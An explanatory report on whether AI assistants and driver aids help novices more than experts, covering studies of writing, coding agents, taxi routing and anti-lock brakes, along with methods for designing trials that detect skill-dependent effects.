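In this invented example, the AI's draft is worth 64 points, and comments help writers close three-quarters of the distance instead of half.

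| | Own first draft | Best possible | Final, alone | Final, from the AI's draft | Final, with comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 50 | 70 | 60 | 67 | 65 |
| Expert | 80 | 90 | 85 | 77 | 87.5 |

The AI's draft produces a crossover, in which the novice gains 7 points and the expert loses 8. Comments produce levelling, in which the novice gains 5 points and the expert gains 2.5. The expert loses with the AI's draft because it is worse than the expert's own, and revision removes only half of the difference. If the AI's draft were worth 84 points, the expert would finish with 87 and gain 2. The harm that Chen and Chan found may therefore disappear with models whose draft advertisements are better than the experts' own first drafts.

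Something similar might have happened to the law students. Schwarcz told JD Journal (2023) that once someone else has framed an issue, people tend to stop assessing it independently. In the later trial of GPT-4, students were told in training to assess each assignment themselves before using the model. That may have protected the better students, but the two studies differed in too many other ways to tell.

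To test the explanation, an evaluator could randomly assign experts to write alone, edit an AI draft, or write their own draft and then receive comments. Saving every version would show how much of the AI's draft the experts kept and whether their usual ideas were missing. The evaluator should also record how long each text takes, because an expert might reasonably accept a slightly worse text that takes a quarter as long to write.

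### When experts gain and novices lose

The AI business adviser tested in Kenya had the opposite effect, with losses among owners of struggling businesses and possible gains among owners of successful ones. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) examined the conversations to find the cause. They report that the two groups did not seem to differ in the questions they asked or the advice they received, but did differ in which advice they chose and put into practice.

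This fits the accuracy formula, in which novices can lose if they are bad at telling right advice from wrong. A support agent can often see within minutes whether a suggestion has solved a customer's problem, but a shopkeeper may wait months to learn whether a price cut was a mistake. That could be why weaker performers gained in customer support and lost in running a business, though no study has tested this. Business success is also only an indirect sign of the owner's skill, since it depends on location, capital and competition too.

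*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* cites Roldan's study of a university debating competition, which also found larger gains among stronger performers. Debaters, like business owners, have to choose which of the AI's suggestions to use. An evaluator should therefore record which suggestions people acted on, as well as which they saw. If novices lose because they choose badly, a control that makes advice easier to reject will not help them unless they also learn which advice to reject.

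### Experts who check more and finish less

Newer assistants can do much more of a task by themselves, so a user's skill may show mainly in what they delegate and how carefully they check the results. In the October 2026 study by Ma and colleagues, 20 professionals had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, a task taken from a real hiring test for data scientists. They all used the same coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

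The data did not record who had left. Without guidance, the agent would make up that information from some of the variables and then "predict" it from the same variables, so its accuracy of about 90% was meaningless. Fifteen participants produced a trained model, and 11 of these contained this error.

Participants who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to submit an invalid solution. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and questioned the agent's assumptions, and got less done in the time available. Participants who trusted the agent more were more confident in the result, but their work was no better.

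Everyone used the agent on the main task, so the study can't show whether it helped or harmed anybody. It does show how a poor choice of score could create a false crossover. Suppose experts would complete 50% of the task without the agent and 45% with it, while novices would complete 20% without it and 70% with it. A completeness score would show a gain for novices and a loss for experts, even if most of the novices' extra work was invalid.

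Checking the quality of the work can also show how far novices still are from experts. In a 2024 experiment at the trading firm IG Group, 78 employees used AI to plan and write investment articles. *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) reports their average grades out of 5.

| | Planning | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| 12 web analysts, who normally write the articles | 4.12 | 3.96 |
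| 26 marketing specialists | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| 40 technology specialists | 4.05 | 3.42 |

With AI, all three groups planned about equally well, but the technology specialists wrote noticeably worse articles than the others. Across the groups, the average writing time fell from 87 minutes to 22. Judging by the grades, marketers using AI seem closer than technology specialists to being able to write the articles, a difference that a firm would miss if it looked only at time. It is unclear whether AI made the analysts' own articles better or worse, because there are no grades for articles they wrote without it.

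## What studies of driver aids found

Studies have found little sign that driver aids make skilled drivers worse, but few have checked. In the clearest comparison by measured skill, an AI that suggested routes helped weaker Japanese taxi drivers and made almost no difference to the best ones, which narrowed the gap between them (levelling). In a truck simulator, stability control helped both new and experienced drivers. Research on brakes and steering shows that an aid can work well on a test track but less well on the road.

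### Aids that advise, warn or act

Some driver aids act without waiting for a decision, because a driver in a skid has no time to review a suggestion as a writer can review an AI's draft. An aid that *advises* recommends a choice, such as a route; one that *warns* draws attention to a danger, such as drifting out of the lane; and one that *acts* works the brakes, engine or steering itself.

Anti-lock brakes (ABS) and stability control both adjust a car's braking automatically. Kahane and Dang (2009) explain how they work in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*. If a driver brakes so hard that the front wheels lock, the car slides straight ahead and the driver can't steer it. If the rear wheels lock, the car can spin. ABS senses that a wheel is about to lock, then releases and reapplies its brake many times a second for as long as the driver presses firmly on the pedal.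 Stability control compares the direction the driver is steering with how the vehicle is actually turning. If they differ too much, it brakes individual wheels or cuts engine power, even when the driver isn't braking.

Steering guidance predicts the car's path and applies a force to the steering wheel to bring the car back towards the middle of the lane. The driver can follow the force or steer against it.

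| Aid | Type | How the driver can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Route suggestions | Advises | Take another route |
| Lane departure alarm | Warns | Ignore it |
| Steering guidance | Acts | Steer against it |
| Anti-lock brakes | Acts | Ease off the pedal, but not brake hard with locked wheels |
| Stability control | Acts | Usually only in advance, if the vehicle has an off switch |

Some motorcycles let the rider choose an ABS setting beforehand. In *A Comparison of Motorcycle Braking Performance with and without Anti-Lock Braking*, Dinges and Hoover tested one with sport, race and off settings.

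If the driver can't reject the aid's actions, the acceptance rate in the accuracy formula is effectively 100%. Whenever the aid acts, the effect then depends only on whether its action is better than what the driver would have done, so an expert's skill at spotting the aid's mistakes offers no protection.

### Taxi drivers with demand forecasts

Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *AI, Skill, and Productivity*, studied 520 taxi drivers in Yokohama who could use an app called AI Navi for free in December 2019. The app predicted where customers would be and suggested a route. *Management Science* published the study in 2026.

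The researchers compared each driver's searches with and without the app, adjusting for the district, date and hour, and found that the app cut search time by 5.1%. The unadjusted averages, 15.6 minutes with the app on and 11.7 minutes with it off, are misleading because drivers chose when to switch it on and tended to do so when customers were scarce.

To measure skill, they used how quickly each driver had found customers in October and November, again adjusting for place and time.

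| Skill before the trial | Change in search time with the app |
|---|---|
| Lowest third | −7.4% |
| Middle third | −6.1% |
| Highest third | About zero |

The gap between the highest and lowest thirds narrowed by 14%. Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain this, because it would affect a driver's December searches equally whether the app was on or off.

The more skilled half of drivers followed 64% of the app's suggested routes and the less skilled half 62%, so ignoring the app does not explain why the best drivers didn't benefit. A more likely explanation is that its forecasts were about as good as the best drivers' own judgement, which is the break-even point in the accuracy formula. Fares per ride did not clearly change, so weaker drivers don't seem to have saved time by picking up less valuable customers.

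The estimates show levelling, but the one for the highest third is imprecise, so a small loss is possible. The comparison also assumes that, after the adjustments, drivers switched the app on roughly at random. If the best drivers used it only when they had run out of ideas, the study would understate their gain. A second method used drivers' unfamiliarity with the last customer's destination to help account for when they chose to use the app. It gave a similar average saving of 4.7%.

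### Stability control in a truck simulator

Markkula, Benderius and colleagues (2013), in *Effects of experience and electronic stability control on low friction collision avoidance*, tested whether stability control could hinder experienced drivers. The system uses the steering wheel and the truck's speed to estimate what the driver wants the truck to do. An experienced driver may control a skid differently from the way the system is designed for, so the driver and the system could work against each other.

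In the simulator, a car overtook the truck, moved in front of it and braked. The road had become slippery without looking any different, and the driver had to steer as well as brake to avoid a crash. Twelve drivers had held a licence for a heavy truck with a trailer for an average of about seven months, and twelve others for an average of 22 years. Each driver faced the emergency six times with stability control and six times without it, and knew each time whether it was on.

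The table gives effect sizes on a scale where 0 is no effect, about 0.3 is medium and about 0.5 is large. All four effects are improvements.

| Outcome | Inexperienced drivers | Experienced drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Less skidding | 0.45 (significant) | 0.34 (not significant) |
| Fewer losses of control | 0.45 (significant) | 0.46 (significant) |

The average reductions in skidding and loss of control were smaller among experienced drivers, but Markkula and colleagues call the evidence for a difference inconclusive. The skidding result doesn't establish that experienced drivers gained less, because one group's result can be significant and the other's not even when the difference between them is small, and each group had only twelve drivers. The results for loss of control are strong evidence against a crossover on this task, because the test statistics imply that no driver in either group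 lost control more often with the system than without it.

The researchers also tested 48 drivers who did not expect the emergency. Stability control made no detectable difference, but only nine drivers swerved sharply enough for it to matter. Three of those nine lost control, two of them with the system on. Experienced drivers made more large steering corrections with the system on than with it off, while inexperienced drivers made fewer. This could mean that the system was working against the experienced drivers, or that they were overcorrecting. The difference did not appear in the repeated emergencies, where the system had many more chances to intervene.

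Inexperienced drivers crashed more often in the surprise test, mainly because they started to steer too late. Everyone who started to steer less than about two seconds before reaching the car hit it. Stability control can't correct late steering, because it helps only once the truck starts to slide.

Years of experience may also be a poor guide to skill in an emergency. In *Emergency braking performance of motorcycle riders*, Huertas-Leyva et al. (2019) found that neither years of riding nor riders' ratings of their own skill correlated with how well they braked.

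### Anti-lock brakes on motorcycles and cars

A driver or rider has to brake hard to get the full benefit of ABS. In *Does ABS ensure good performance in emergency braking for less skilled motorcyclists?* (2023), six experienced riders braked to avoid a mock-up of a car turning across their path. The most skilled rider used the front ABS for 93.7% of the braking time and slowed at 7.71 metres per second squared. Two riders used it for 9.6% and 27.4% of the time, and the worst performer slowed at 5.2 metres per second squared. At these rates, the worst performer would need about 12 metres to stop from 40 km/h, and the most skilled rider would need about 8.

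The less skilled riders may have been afraid to brake harder. When the rider with the worst emergency performance could plan when to brake, front ABS use rose from 9.6% to 26.8% of the time and deceleration rose to 6.24. A test in which riders know in advance when to brake can therefore overstate how well they will use ABS in an emergency.

Skilled riders may gain more from ABS, which would be the reverse pattern, but these results can't confirm it because all the riders compared had ABS. The best rider might also have stopped well without it, so the size of each rider's gain is unknown. Insurance data suggest a benefit on average. *Evaluation of motorcycle antilock braking systems* found 21% fewer collision claims for motorcycles with ABS, after accounting for riders' records of car insurance claims. This adjustment makes it less likely that the difference arose only because safer riders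 chose ABS, but the figure doesn't show how the effect varies with skill.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had a different problem with ABS in cars. Expert drivers had made 494 straight-line test stops with four-wheel ABS, and the vehicle never swung round. Kahane and Dang then examined fatal crashes from 1995 to 2007.

| Fatal crashes of passenger cars | Change with ABS (90% interval) |
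|---|---|
| All | −1% (−4% to +2%) |
| Running off the road | +9% (+3% to +15%) |
| Running off wet, snowy or icy roads | +34% (+20% to +50%) |
| Hitting pedestrians, cyclists or animals | −13% (−20% to −5%) |
| At-fault collisions with vehicles on wet, snowy or icy roads | −12% (−20% to −3%) |

The average effect was again near zero, but this time the gains and losses were in different types of crash. ABS reduced car crashes of all severities combined by 6%.

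NHTSA began looking for an explanation in the 1990s, when early data showed a 28% increase in fatal run-off-road crashes. One theory was that drivers pumped the brake pedal or let go of it when they felt it vibrate. Another was that panicking drivers swerved, and ABS let the car follow the steering off the road.

McGehee, Mazzae and colleagues (2000), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake Systems Research Program Task 5, Part 1*, tested 120 drivers in a simulator where a vehicle cut across them at a junction. They saw no misuse of ABS, and an instruction video did not reduce crashes. Mazzae, Barickman and colleagues (2003), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 5.2/5.3*, ran a similar test on a track. Some drivers steered too much, but few left the road as a result, and ABS significantly reduced crashes on wet surfaces.

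Kahane and Dang also describe an analysis by Harless and Hoffer that linked the early increase to alcohol. In 1993–95, drivers of cars with ABS who had been drinking had 64% more fatal crashes than expected, while sober drivers had 11% fewer. This resembles a crossover by sobriety rather than skill. The increase among drinking drivers had disappeared by 1996–98.

The cause of the remaining 9% increase is unknown. The test-track results may have overstated the benefit because the experts knew to brake firmly and steer delicately, which an ordinary driver in a panic may not manage. Testing an aid only on experts can therefore hide a problem that affects everyone else. Stability control cuts fatal run-off-road crashes in cars by an estimated 36%, which more than offsets the increase. Together, the two systems cut these crashes by about 30% (1.09 × 0.64 ≈ 0.70).

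### Does steering guidance lead drivers to speed?

Drivers may respond to an aid by taking more risks. *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?* (Melman, de Winter and Abbink, 2017) tested this with 24 people in a simulator. Each drove a narrow, curved lane between cones without guidance and with three versions of it. They were told to drive normally and hit as few cones as possible.

| Guidance | Average speed, km/h | Time off the road |
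|---|---|---|
| None | 105.7 | 7.2% |
| Continuous | 113.3 | 3.4% |
| Continuous, but fading out from 125 to 130 km/h | 106.4 | 3.3% |
| Only when the car was about to drift | 108.3 | 3.9% |

Continuous guidance led people to drive about 7% faster, which gives a car 15% more energy in a crash. The other two versions did not raise speed significantly, and drivers still kept to the lane better than without guidance. A designer can therefore keep most of the benefit without encouraging speeding. All the drivers had held a licence for at least five years, and the comparison did not separate them by skill.

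The evidence that drivers adapt to ABS in this way is mixed. Melman and colleagues cite a study in which taxis with ABS followed other vehicles more closely than taxis without it. NHTSA measured speeds on real roads and found no significant difference between cars with and without ABS, although the cars with ABS were slightly faster on average at every site.

Two recent simulator studies of partial automation focused on other questions. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compared manual steering with two ways of dividing the steering between driver and car. *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2025) studied distraction and road complexity, and found that drivers kept to the speed limit better with adaptive cruise control. Shared steering can also be used to teach racing, as in *Cyber Racing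 Coach* (2025).

There is very little controlled evidence that aids make expert drivers worse. The closest evidence is the extra steering corrections that experienced truck drivers made, but these are a sign of effort, and the drivers did not clearly do worse.

### Why lap times and crashes can give opposite verdicts

Racing drivers try to get as close as they can to the point where the tyres lose grip. *Accelerating Autonomy* (2024) reports interviews with eleven racing experts, who often treated a minimal lap time as a sign that the car had reached its limit. They distinguished the car's limit from the driver's limit, where that driver loses control but a better one might not. In *Benchmarking of a software stack for autonomous racing* (2020), a professional driver stayed closer to the car's limit than racing software did, and the car slid more.

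Stability control that brakes during every slide would slow a professional who still had the car under control. It could also prevent the occasional slide the professional would have misjudged. The lap times in this invented example exclude laps with a spin.

| | Lap time without | Lap time with | Spins per 1,000 laps without | Spins per 1,000 laps with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 120 s | 117 s | 100 | 30 |
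| Expert | 100 s | 101 s | 20 | 5 |

With the aid, the novice laps three seconds faster and the expert one second slower, a crossover. Both drivers also spin less often, and because the novice improves more, the effect on spins is levelling. The expert's slower average depends on leaving spins out of the lap times. If each spin adds 80 seconds to a lap, the expert averages 101.6 seconds without the aid and 101.4 with it. On a public road, preventing spins would matter far more than the lost second.

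Evaluators can also reach different verdicts on an aid that makes drivers faster. Continuous steering guidance raised speed and improved lane keeping. A racing team would count both as improvements, but a road safety agency would have to weigh the better lane keeping against the danger of higher speeds.

An aid might avoid some of the conflict by intervening more gently. In *Stability Control for Real World Testing in Autonomous Racing* (2026), a driverless car started to slide on a fast lap. The system steadied it by reducing the steering angle without braking, and the car kept accelerating. When the car began to spin on another occasion, the system also braked. Braking only in serious slides might slow an expert down less, but testing that would require human drivers.

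## Measuring skill and designing the comparison

Most of the trials described so far can't show whether an assistant helps novices and harms experts, because they included no novices, included too few experts, or ranked participants' skill by the same scores used to measure the effect of assistance. Evaluators can avoid the last problem fairly cheaply by testing skill on separate cases, but finding enough experts costs more.

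### The procedure, in order

1. Write down the skill measure and the harm threshold before collecting any data. The plan should say how the trial will measure skill, where it will draw the line between novices and experts, and how large a loss among experts would count as harm (3 percentage points of accuracy, say). *Methodological criteria for the assessment of moderators in systematic reviews* requires researchers to choose the difference that matters in advance instead of taking it from the results. *An approach to addressing subpopulation considerations in systematic reviews* adds that the plan should ideally predict the direction of the difference too.

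2. Test everyone's skill without assistance, on cases that will not appear in the main trial, before anyone learns their condition. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) expects skill in the field and experience with AI to alter the effect of assistance more than anything else, so the evaluator should record both.

3. Randomise assistance separately within each skill group. If 40 people include eight experts and the evaluator simply assigns 20 people to each condition at random, there is a 24% chance that one condition will get six or more of the experts. Randomising the eight experts separately guarantees four in each.

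4. Give every skill group both easy and difficult cases in both conditions. The loss in the mammography analysis appeared only on difficult cancers, and a trial with mostly easy cases would have missed it. One good arrangement uses two equally difficult sets of cases. Half of each skill group does the first set with assistance and the second without, and the other half does the reverse. People outside the trial should attempt the cases beforehand to establish how difficult they are. If the assistance is likely to change how people later work alone, each person should stay in one condition.

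5. Score the results without knowing the condition. The same guidelines recommend removing identifying details, shuffling the work and using graders who have no other role in the trial. Graders may still recognise AI-assisted writing by its style, so the evaluator should ask them to guess the condition of each piece. If they guess much better than chance, they were not really blind to it.

6. Compare people by the condition they were assigned to, whether or not they used the assistant. People who choose to use it may differ from those who don't, and dropping the non-users would undo the randomisation.

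Low use can distort the comparison between novices and experts even when the evaluator follows all six steps. Lobentanzer describes a trial of AI tools that draft doctors' notes, in which about 15% of the doctors who received a tool never used it. Suppose an assistant adds 10 points to each case where it is used, but novices use it on 80% of their cases and experts on 20%. Comparing people by assigned condition will show a gain of 8 points for novices and 2 for experts, which looks like levelling. Dividing each gain by the group's rate of use gives 10 points for both, provided that having the assistant makes no difference on cases where people don't use it. An organisation deciding whether to supply the assistant needs the gains by assigned condition, while a designer trying to improve it needs the gains adjusted for use.

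### Years of experience, measured ability and familiarity

Years of experience are easy to record, and luck during the trial can't affect them. But they are a poor measure of skill when long practice has not made people better, as with the motorcyclists whose years of riding did not predict how well they braked. More experienced people may also differ in other ways that change the effect of assistance, such as using AI tools less.

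When experience is only weakly linked to skill, grouping people by experience can hide a real crossover. Suppose the effect of an assistant falls steadily as skill rises, averaging +8 points in the less skilled half and −8 in the more skilled half. If years of experience correlate with skill at 0.3, splitting people by experience will show effects of only about +2.4 and −2.4. Detecting that smaller difference takes about 11 times as many people. A trial that finds no difference by experience is therefore poor evidence of no difference by skill.

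Measured ability is the best choice for the main analysis because no other option measures skill directly. But scores on a short test depend partly on luck, an easy test can't separate good performers from excellent ones, and a test of a different skill from the one the task requires may rank people in the wrong order. A multiple-choice exam on contract law, for example, may not identify the lawyers who draft the best contracts.

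Familiarity depends on both the person and the task. A programmer may know one project thoroughly and be new to another, so an evaluator can compare how assistance affects the same person's familiar and unfamiliar work. According to Lobentanzer, the same agent in the customer-support study gained more from AI on relatively rare problems. However, rare problems may differ from common ones in other ways, including how well the AI handles them. Familiarity also doesn't guarantee skill, since people can do the same task badly for years. If evaluators rely on people's own ratings of familiarity, they should collect the ratings before people learn whether they will have assistance.

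### A false crossover produced by luck

Imagine 1,000 readers who are all equally good. Each has a true accuracy of 70%. They read 50 cases alone and 50 comparable cases with an assistant that has no effect. Their scores will still differ by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points

The top fifth of a bell curve averages 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. The top fifth of readers by unaided score will therefore average about 1.4 × 6.5 ≈ 9 points above their true accuracy, and the bottom fifth about 9 points below. With the assistant, both groups return to 70% on average.

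| Readers, ranked by unaided score | Without | With | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom fifth | 61% | 70% | +9 |
| Middle fifth | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Top fifth | 79% | 70% | −9 |

This is a false crossover. Recruiting more readers would only narrow the intervals around the wrong estimates. Giving each reader four times as many cases would halve the size of the false crossover.

Split sampling removes it. The analyst randomly divides each reader's 50 unaided cases in half, ranks the readers on one half, and uses the other as the unaided score.

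| Readers, ranked on 25 unaided cases | Score on those cases | Without, on the other 25 | With | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom fifth | 57% | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Top fifth | 83% | 70% | 70% | 0 |

The top readers were still lucky on the cases that ranked them, but that luck is no longer part of the measured effect. The analyst then swaps the halves, repeats the process with other random splits and averages the results. Every split reuses the same readers, so the analyst must not count each one as new data when calculating the interval. A separate skill test before the trial is a simpler way to keep luck in the ranking out of the measured effect.

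Ranking people imperfectly still shrinks the measured difference between groups. If readers' true accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 6.5 points, the difference in effect between the top and bottom groups, ranked by a 25-case test, would be about 58% of what a perfect ranking would show. This would rise to about 71% with 50 cases and 89% with 200. Split sampling can therefore understate a real crossover, but it won't create a false one.

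*Floor Raiser or Ceiling Limiter?* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows why the separate test matters. In the study, 40 children made up stories with an AI system and with a traditional storyboard. Children with low storyboard scores improved with the AI, those with high scores declined on some measures, and the gap between the groups shrank by 83.5%. But the study used the storyboard scores both to group the children and as the baseline. If two storyboard stories by the same child had a correlation of 0.5, luck alone would shrink the gap by about half. Luck would explain the whole 83.5% only if the correlation were as low as about 0.17. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out regression to the mean without an independent test beforehand.

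A less obvious version of the problem arises when an evaluator has no skill test and predicts skill from background facts such as age and education. Abadie, Chingos and West (2013), in *Endogenous Stratification in Randomized Experiments*, examined trials in which evaluators built the prediction from the untreated group's results and then used those results again to measure the effect. An untreated person who does badly by chance lowers the prediction for people like them, and so is more likely to be placed in the low group. The method makes treatments look too good for people with low predicted scores and too bad for people with high ones.

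A trial of a college grant in Wisconsin used this method and found no overall effect on enrolment, but reported a gain of 17 percentage points among the students least likely to stay in college and a loss of 15 points among those most likely to stay. A later paper on the grant left these estimates out. Abadie and colleagues also reanalysed a trial of small school classes, in which the method showed significant harm to the pupils with the highest predicted scores. The harm disappeared when they either used repeated split sampling or predicted each untreated pupil's score without that pupil's own result. In a job-training trial, the same corrections moved most of the estimated benefit from the men with the lowest predicted earnings to those with the highest.

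A steady trend across several skill groups does not rule out this kind of error, because regression to the mean produces such a trend by itself. In the simulated trial, the apparent effect falls from each fifth of the readers to the next. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* argues that a steady trend across three or more groups is less likely to be due to chance than a difference between two. That is reasonable advice about ordinary noise, but not about regression to the mean.

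### How many people the trial needs

Comparing the effects on novices and experts takes many more people than estimating the average effect. The average compares two halves of the sample, those with assistance and those without. The difference in effect compares four quarters, each with half as many people, and the errors of all four add up. With equal groups, the margin of error is therefore twice as wide, and narrowing it to the original width takes four times the sample. If the difference is also only half as large as the average effect, the sample must be four times larger again, or 16 times the original. In general,

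sample for the difference ÷ sample for the average = 4 × (average effect ÷ difference in effect)²

Most of the examples in the table come from *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), by the statistician Andrew Gelman. The last row applies the formula to a smaller difference.

| Effect among novices | Effect among experts | Average | Difference | Sample needed, relative to the average |
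|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 1× |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 4× |
| 25 | 15 | 20 | 10 | 16× |
| 22 | 18 | 20 | 4 | 100× |

Brookes, Whitley and colleagues (2001) found the same pattern in simulations in *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials*. The sample had to be at least 100 times as large when the difference was less than a fifth of the overall effect.

A trial planned around the average effect is therefore likely to miss differences by skill. Gelman calculated in an earlier post with the same title (2018) that a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting a difference half as large. When such a trial finds a significant difference, its estimate is on average about three times the true size. With AI, the more educated group in the Argentina trial still scored 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations higher on writing and content,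 but *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* reports that even this trial, with 1,174 adults, was too small to distinguish the gap from zero.

In a symmetrical crossover the average effect is zero, so the ratio can't be used for planning and the evaluator has to start from the size of the effects in points. The next table is for a trial in which each person works in one condition, scores within each group have a standard deviation of 15 points, and there is an 80% chance of detecting the result at the usual 5% significance level.

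| What the trial must detect | People needed |
|---|---|
| A difference, when novices gain 10 points and experts lose 10 | 70 |
| A difference, when novices gain 10 and experts gain nothing | 280 |
| A difference, when novices gain 10 and experts gain 5 | 1,130 |
| A 5-point loss among experts, who make up half of the sample | 560 |
| A 5-point loss among experts, who make up a fifth of the sample | 1,410 |

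The first three rows match the shapes that *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* calls reversed, fully attenuated and partially attenuated. A large crossover is easier to detect than levelling, but 70 people would only be enough to show that the effects on novices and experts differ. Showing that the experts lost 10 points would take about 140 people, half of them experts. In general, the number of experts needed to detect a loss among experts equals the total number of people needed to detect an average effect of the same size.

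Having each person work in both conditions usually reduces the numbers in the table, because differences between people largely cancel out. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about AI, which adds about 70% to every number in the table.

The evaluator should directly test whether the assistance affects novices and experts differently. Brookes and colleagues simulated trials in which the effects on two groups did not differ. Testing each group separately suggested a difference in 7% to 66% of these trials, while a direct test did so in the expected 5%.

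### Estimating the effect on one person

A manager may want to know which experts an assistant harms, but a single person's result is usually too noisy to show this. For a reader with 50 cases in each condition and an accuracy of about 70%, chance alone gives the measured effect a standard deviation of about 9.2 percentage points.

*Shrinkage* corrects for this by moving each estimate towards the group's average:

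adjusted effect = group average + share of variance that is real × (measured effect − group average)

Suppose a group of experts has an average effect of +2 points, and their measured effects have a variance of 100. Luck accounts for 84 of that, which leaves 16 for real differences, or a share of 0.16. An expert with a measured loss of 14 points then gets an adjusted effect of

2 + 0.16 × (−14 − 2) ≈ −0.6

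After adjustment, the apparent 14-point loss almost vanishes. The assistance could still be harming the expert, because the adjusted estimate has an interval of roughly −8 to +7. If the same result came from 500 cases in each condition, the variance from luck would be 8.4, the real share would be about 0.66 and the adjusted effect would be −8.5, which would give the manager good reason to act.

In the simulated trial, all the variation between readers comes from luck, so every reader's estimate shrinks to the average effect, which is zero.

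The analyst should shrink each person's estimated effect towards the average for people of similar skill, and should measure that skill on separate cases. If novices really gain 10 points and experts really lose 10, shrinking everyone towards the overall average of zero would hide part of both effects.

### Problems that show up in the data

Some people will refuse to work without assistance, as happened in METR's second trial. If they refuse before the evaluator assigns conditions, the comparison is still fair, but it applies only to the people and tasks that remain in the trial. The evaluator can see which people and tasks are missing by comparing those that remain with a full list of the people invited and the eligible tasks.

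Dropping out after assignment is more serious because it can make the two conditions incomparable. Suppose 40 experts work with assistance and average 76 points. Another 40 are assigned to work alone, but eight drop out and the remaining 32 average 80. The assistant appears to cost experts 4 points. If the eight would have averaged 60, the unaided average for all 40 would be 76 and the assistant made no difference. The evaluator should compare the rates of dropouts and unfinished tasks between conditions within each skill group, since a higher rate in one condition is a warning sign. Recalculating the result with low and high guesses for the missing scores shows whether the conclusion depends on them.

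Ceiling effects show up as unaided expert scores bunched near the maximum, often with many perfect scores. A ceiling hides experts' gains. It can also worsen regression to the mean, because someone picked for a perfect score can only score the same or lower next time. A pilot with a few experts will usually reveal the problem in time to add harder cases.

When a trial has too few experts, the interval for the effect on them is wide and the result may depend on one or two people. The analyst can check for this dependence by removing each expert in turn and seeing whether the effect changes sign. Adding more cases per expert only partly makes up for having too few experts. The table uses the variances from the shrinkage example.

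| Experts | Cases per condition, each | Total readings per condition | 95% interval around the experts' average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50 | 300 | ±10.5 points |
| 6 | 500 | 3,000 | ±5.2 points |
| 60 | 50 | 3,000 | ±2.6 points |

For the same number of readings, using 60 experts instead of six halves the width of the interval. Even with unlimited cases, the interval with six experts would still be about ±4 points, because those six might respond differently from other experts.

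Experts are usually scarce, so a sample that mirrors the workforce will contain few of them. *Challenges and Solutions to Pre- and Post-Randomization Subgroup Analyses* notes that unequal groups increase the required sample further. Detecting the same difference in effect takes about 56% more people than an even split would if experts make up a fifth of the sample, and nearly three times as many if they make up a tenth. It is therefore worth recruiting more experts than their share of the workforce, then weighting the results by the workforce's real mix of experts and novices to calculate the average effect.

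## Checking for effects on learning and retained skill

Most of the comparisons so far treat a person's skill as fixed, but using an assistant can change it. Novices may do better today because the assistant does the part of the work they would have learned from. Experts may get worse at work they no longer do themselves. A test of immediate performance misses both effects and can make lost skill look like a benefit of the assistant.

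In this invented example, some people use an assistant for a year while similar colleagues work without it.

| | Everyone at the start, alone | Colleagues after a year, alone | Users after a year, alone | Users after a year, with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 50 | 70 | 58 | 75 |
| Experts | 80 | 80 | 74 | 82 |

If an evaluator tests the users with and without the assistant at the end of the year, it appears to add 17 points for novices and 8 for experts. With the assistant, though, the users score only 5 and 2 points higher than their colleagues who don't use it. When it is unavailable, they score 12 and 6 points lower than those colleagues.

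The remedy is to test everyone unaided before, during and after a period of use, including a comparison group that never has the assistant. Then

effect on skill = change in users' unaided score − change in the comparison group's unaided score

For the novices, this is 8 − 20 = −12. Without a comparison group, the evaluator would see them improve from 50 to 58 and might conclude that the assistant had taught them something. The test during the period of use shows how people cope when the assistant fails, and the one some weeks after they stop using it shows whether any loss lasts.

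### Learning an unfamiliar programming library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) measured how much developers learn from work they do with AI. They gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. None of the developers had used Trio before. Half, chosen at random, had an assistant built on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz on Trio without using AI.

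The developers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on average, or about 15% of the marks. The published figures imply an interval of roughly 1 to 7 points. Anthropic gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without, a slightly larger gap. The AI group was not significantly faster, at about 23 minutes compared with 25, but all 26 of its members finished both tasks, while four of the 26 developers without AI ran out of time. Measuring only immediate performance would therefore have made the assistant look slightly helpful.

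The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill people need for checking an AI's work. The median developer ran into three errors without AI and one with it. Shen and Tamkin think that fixing those errors taught people how the library worked.

More than half of the developers had at least seven years' experience, but all of them were novices with this library. Average scores were lower with AI at every level of experience, so there was no sign that experience protected people.

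Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users by how they had used it.

| Style of use | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then had the AI write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
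| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

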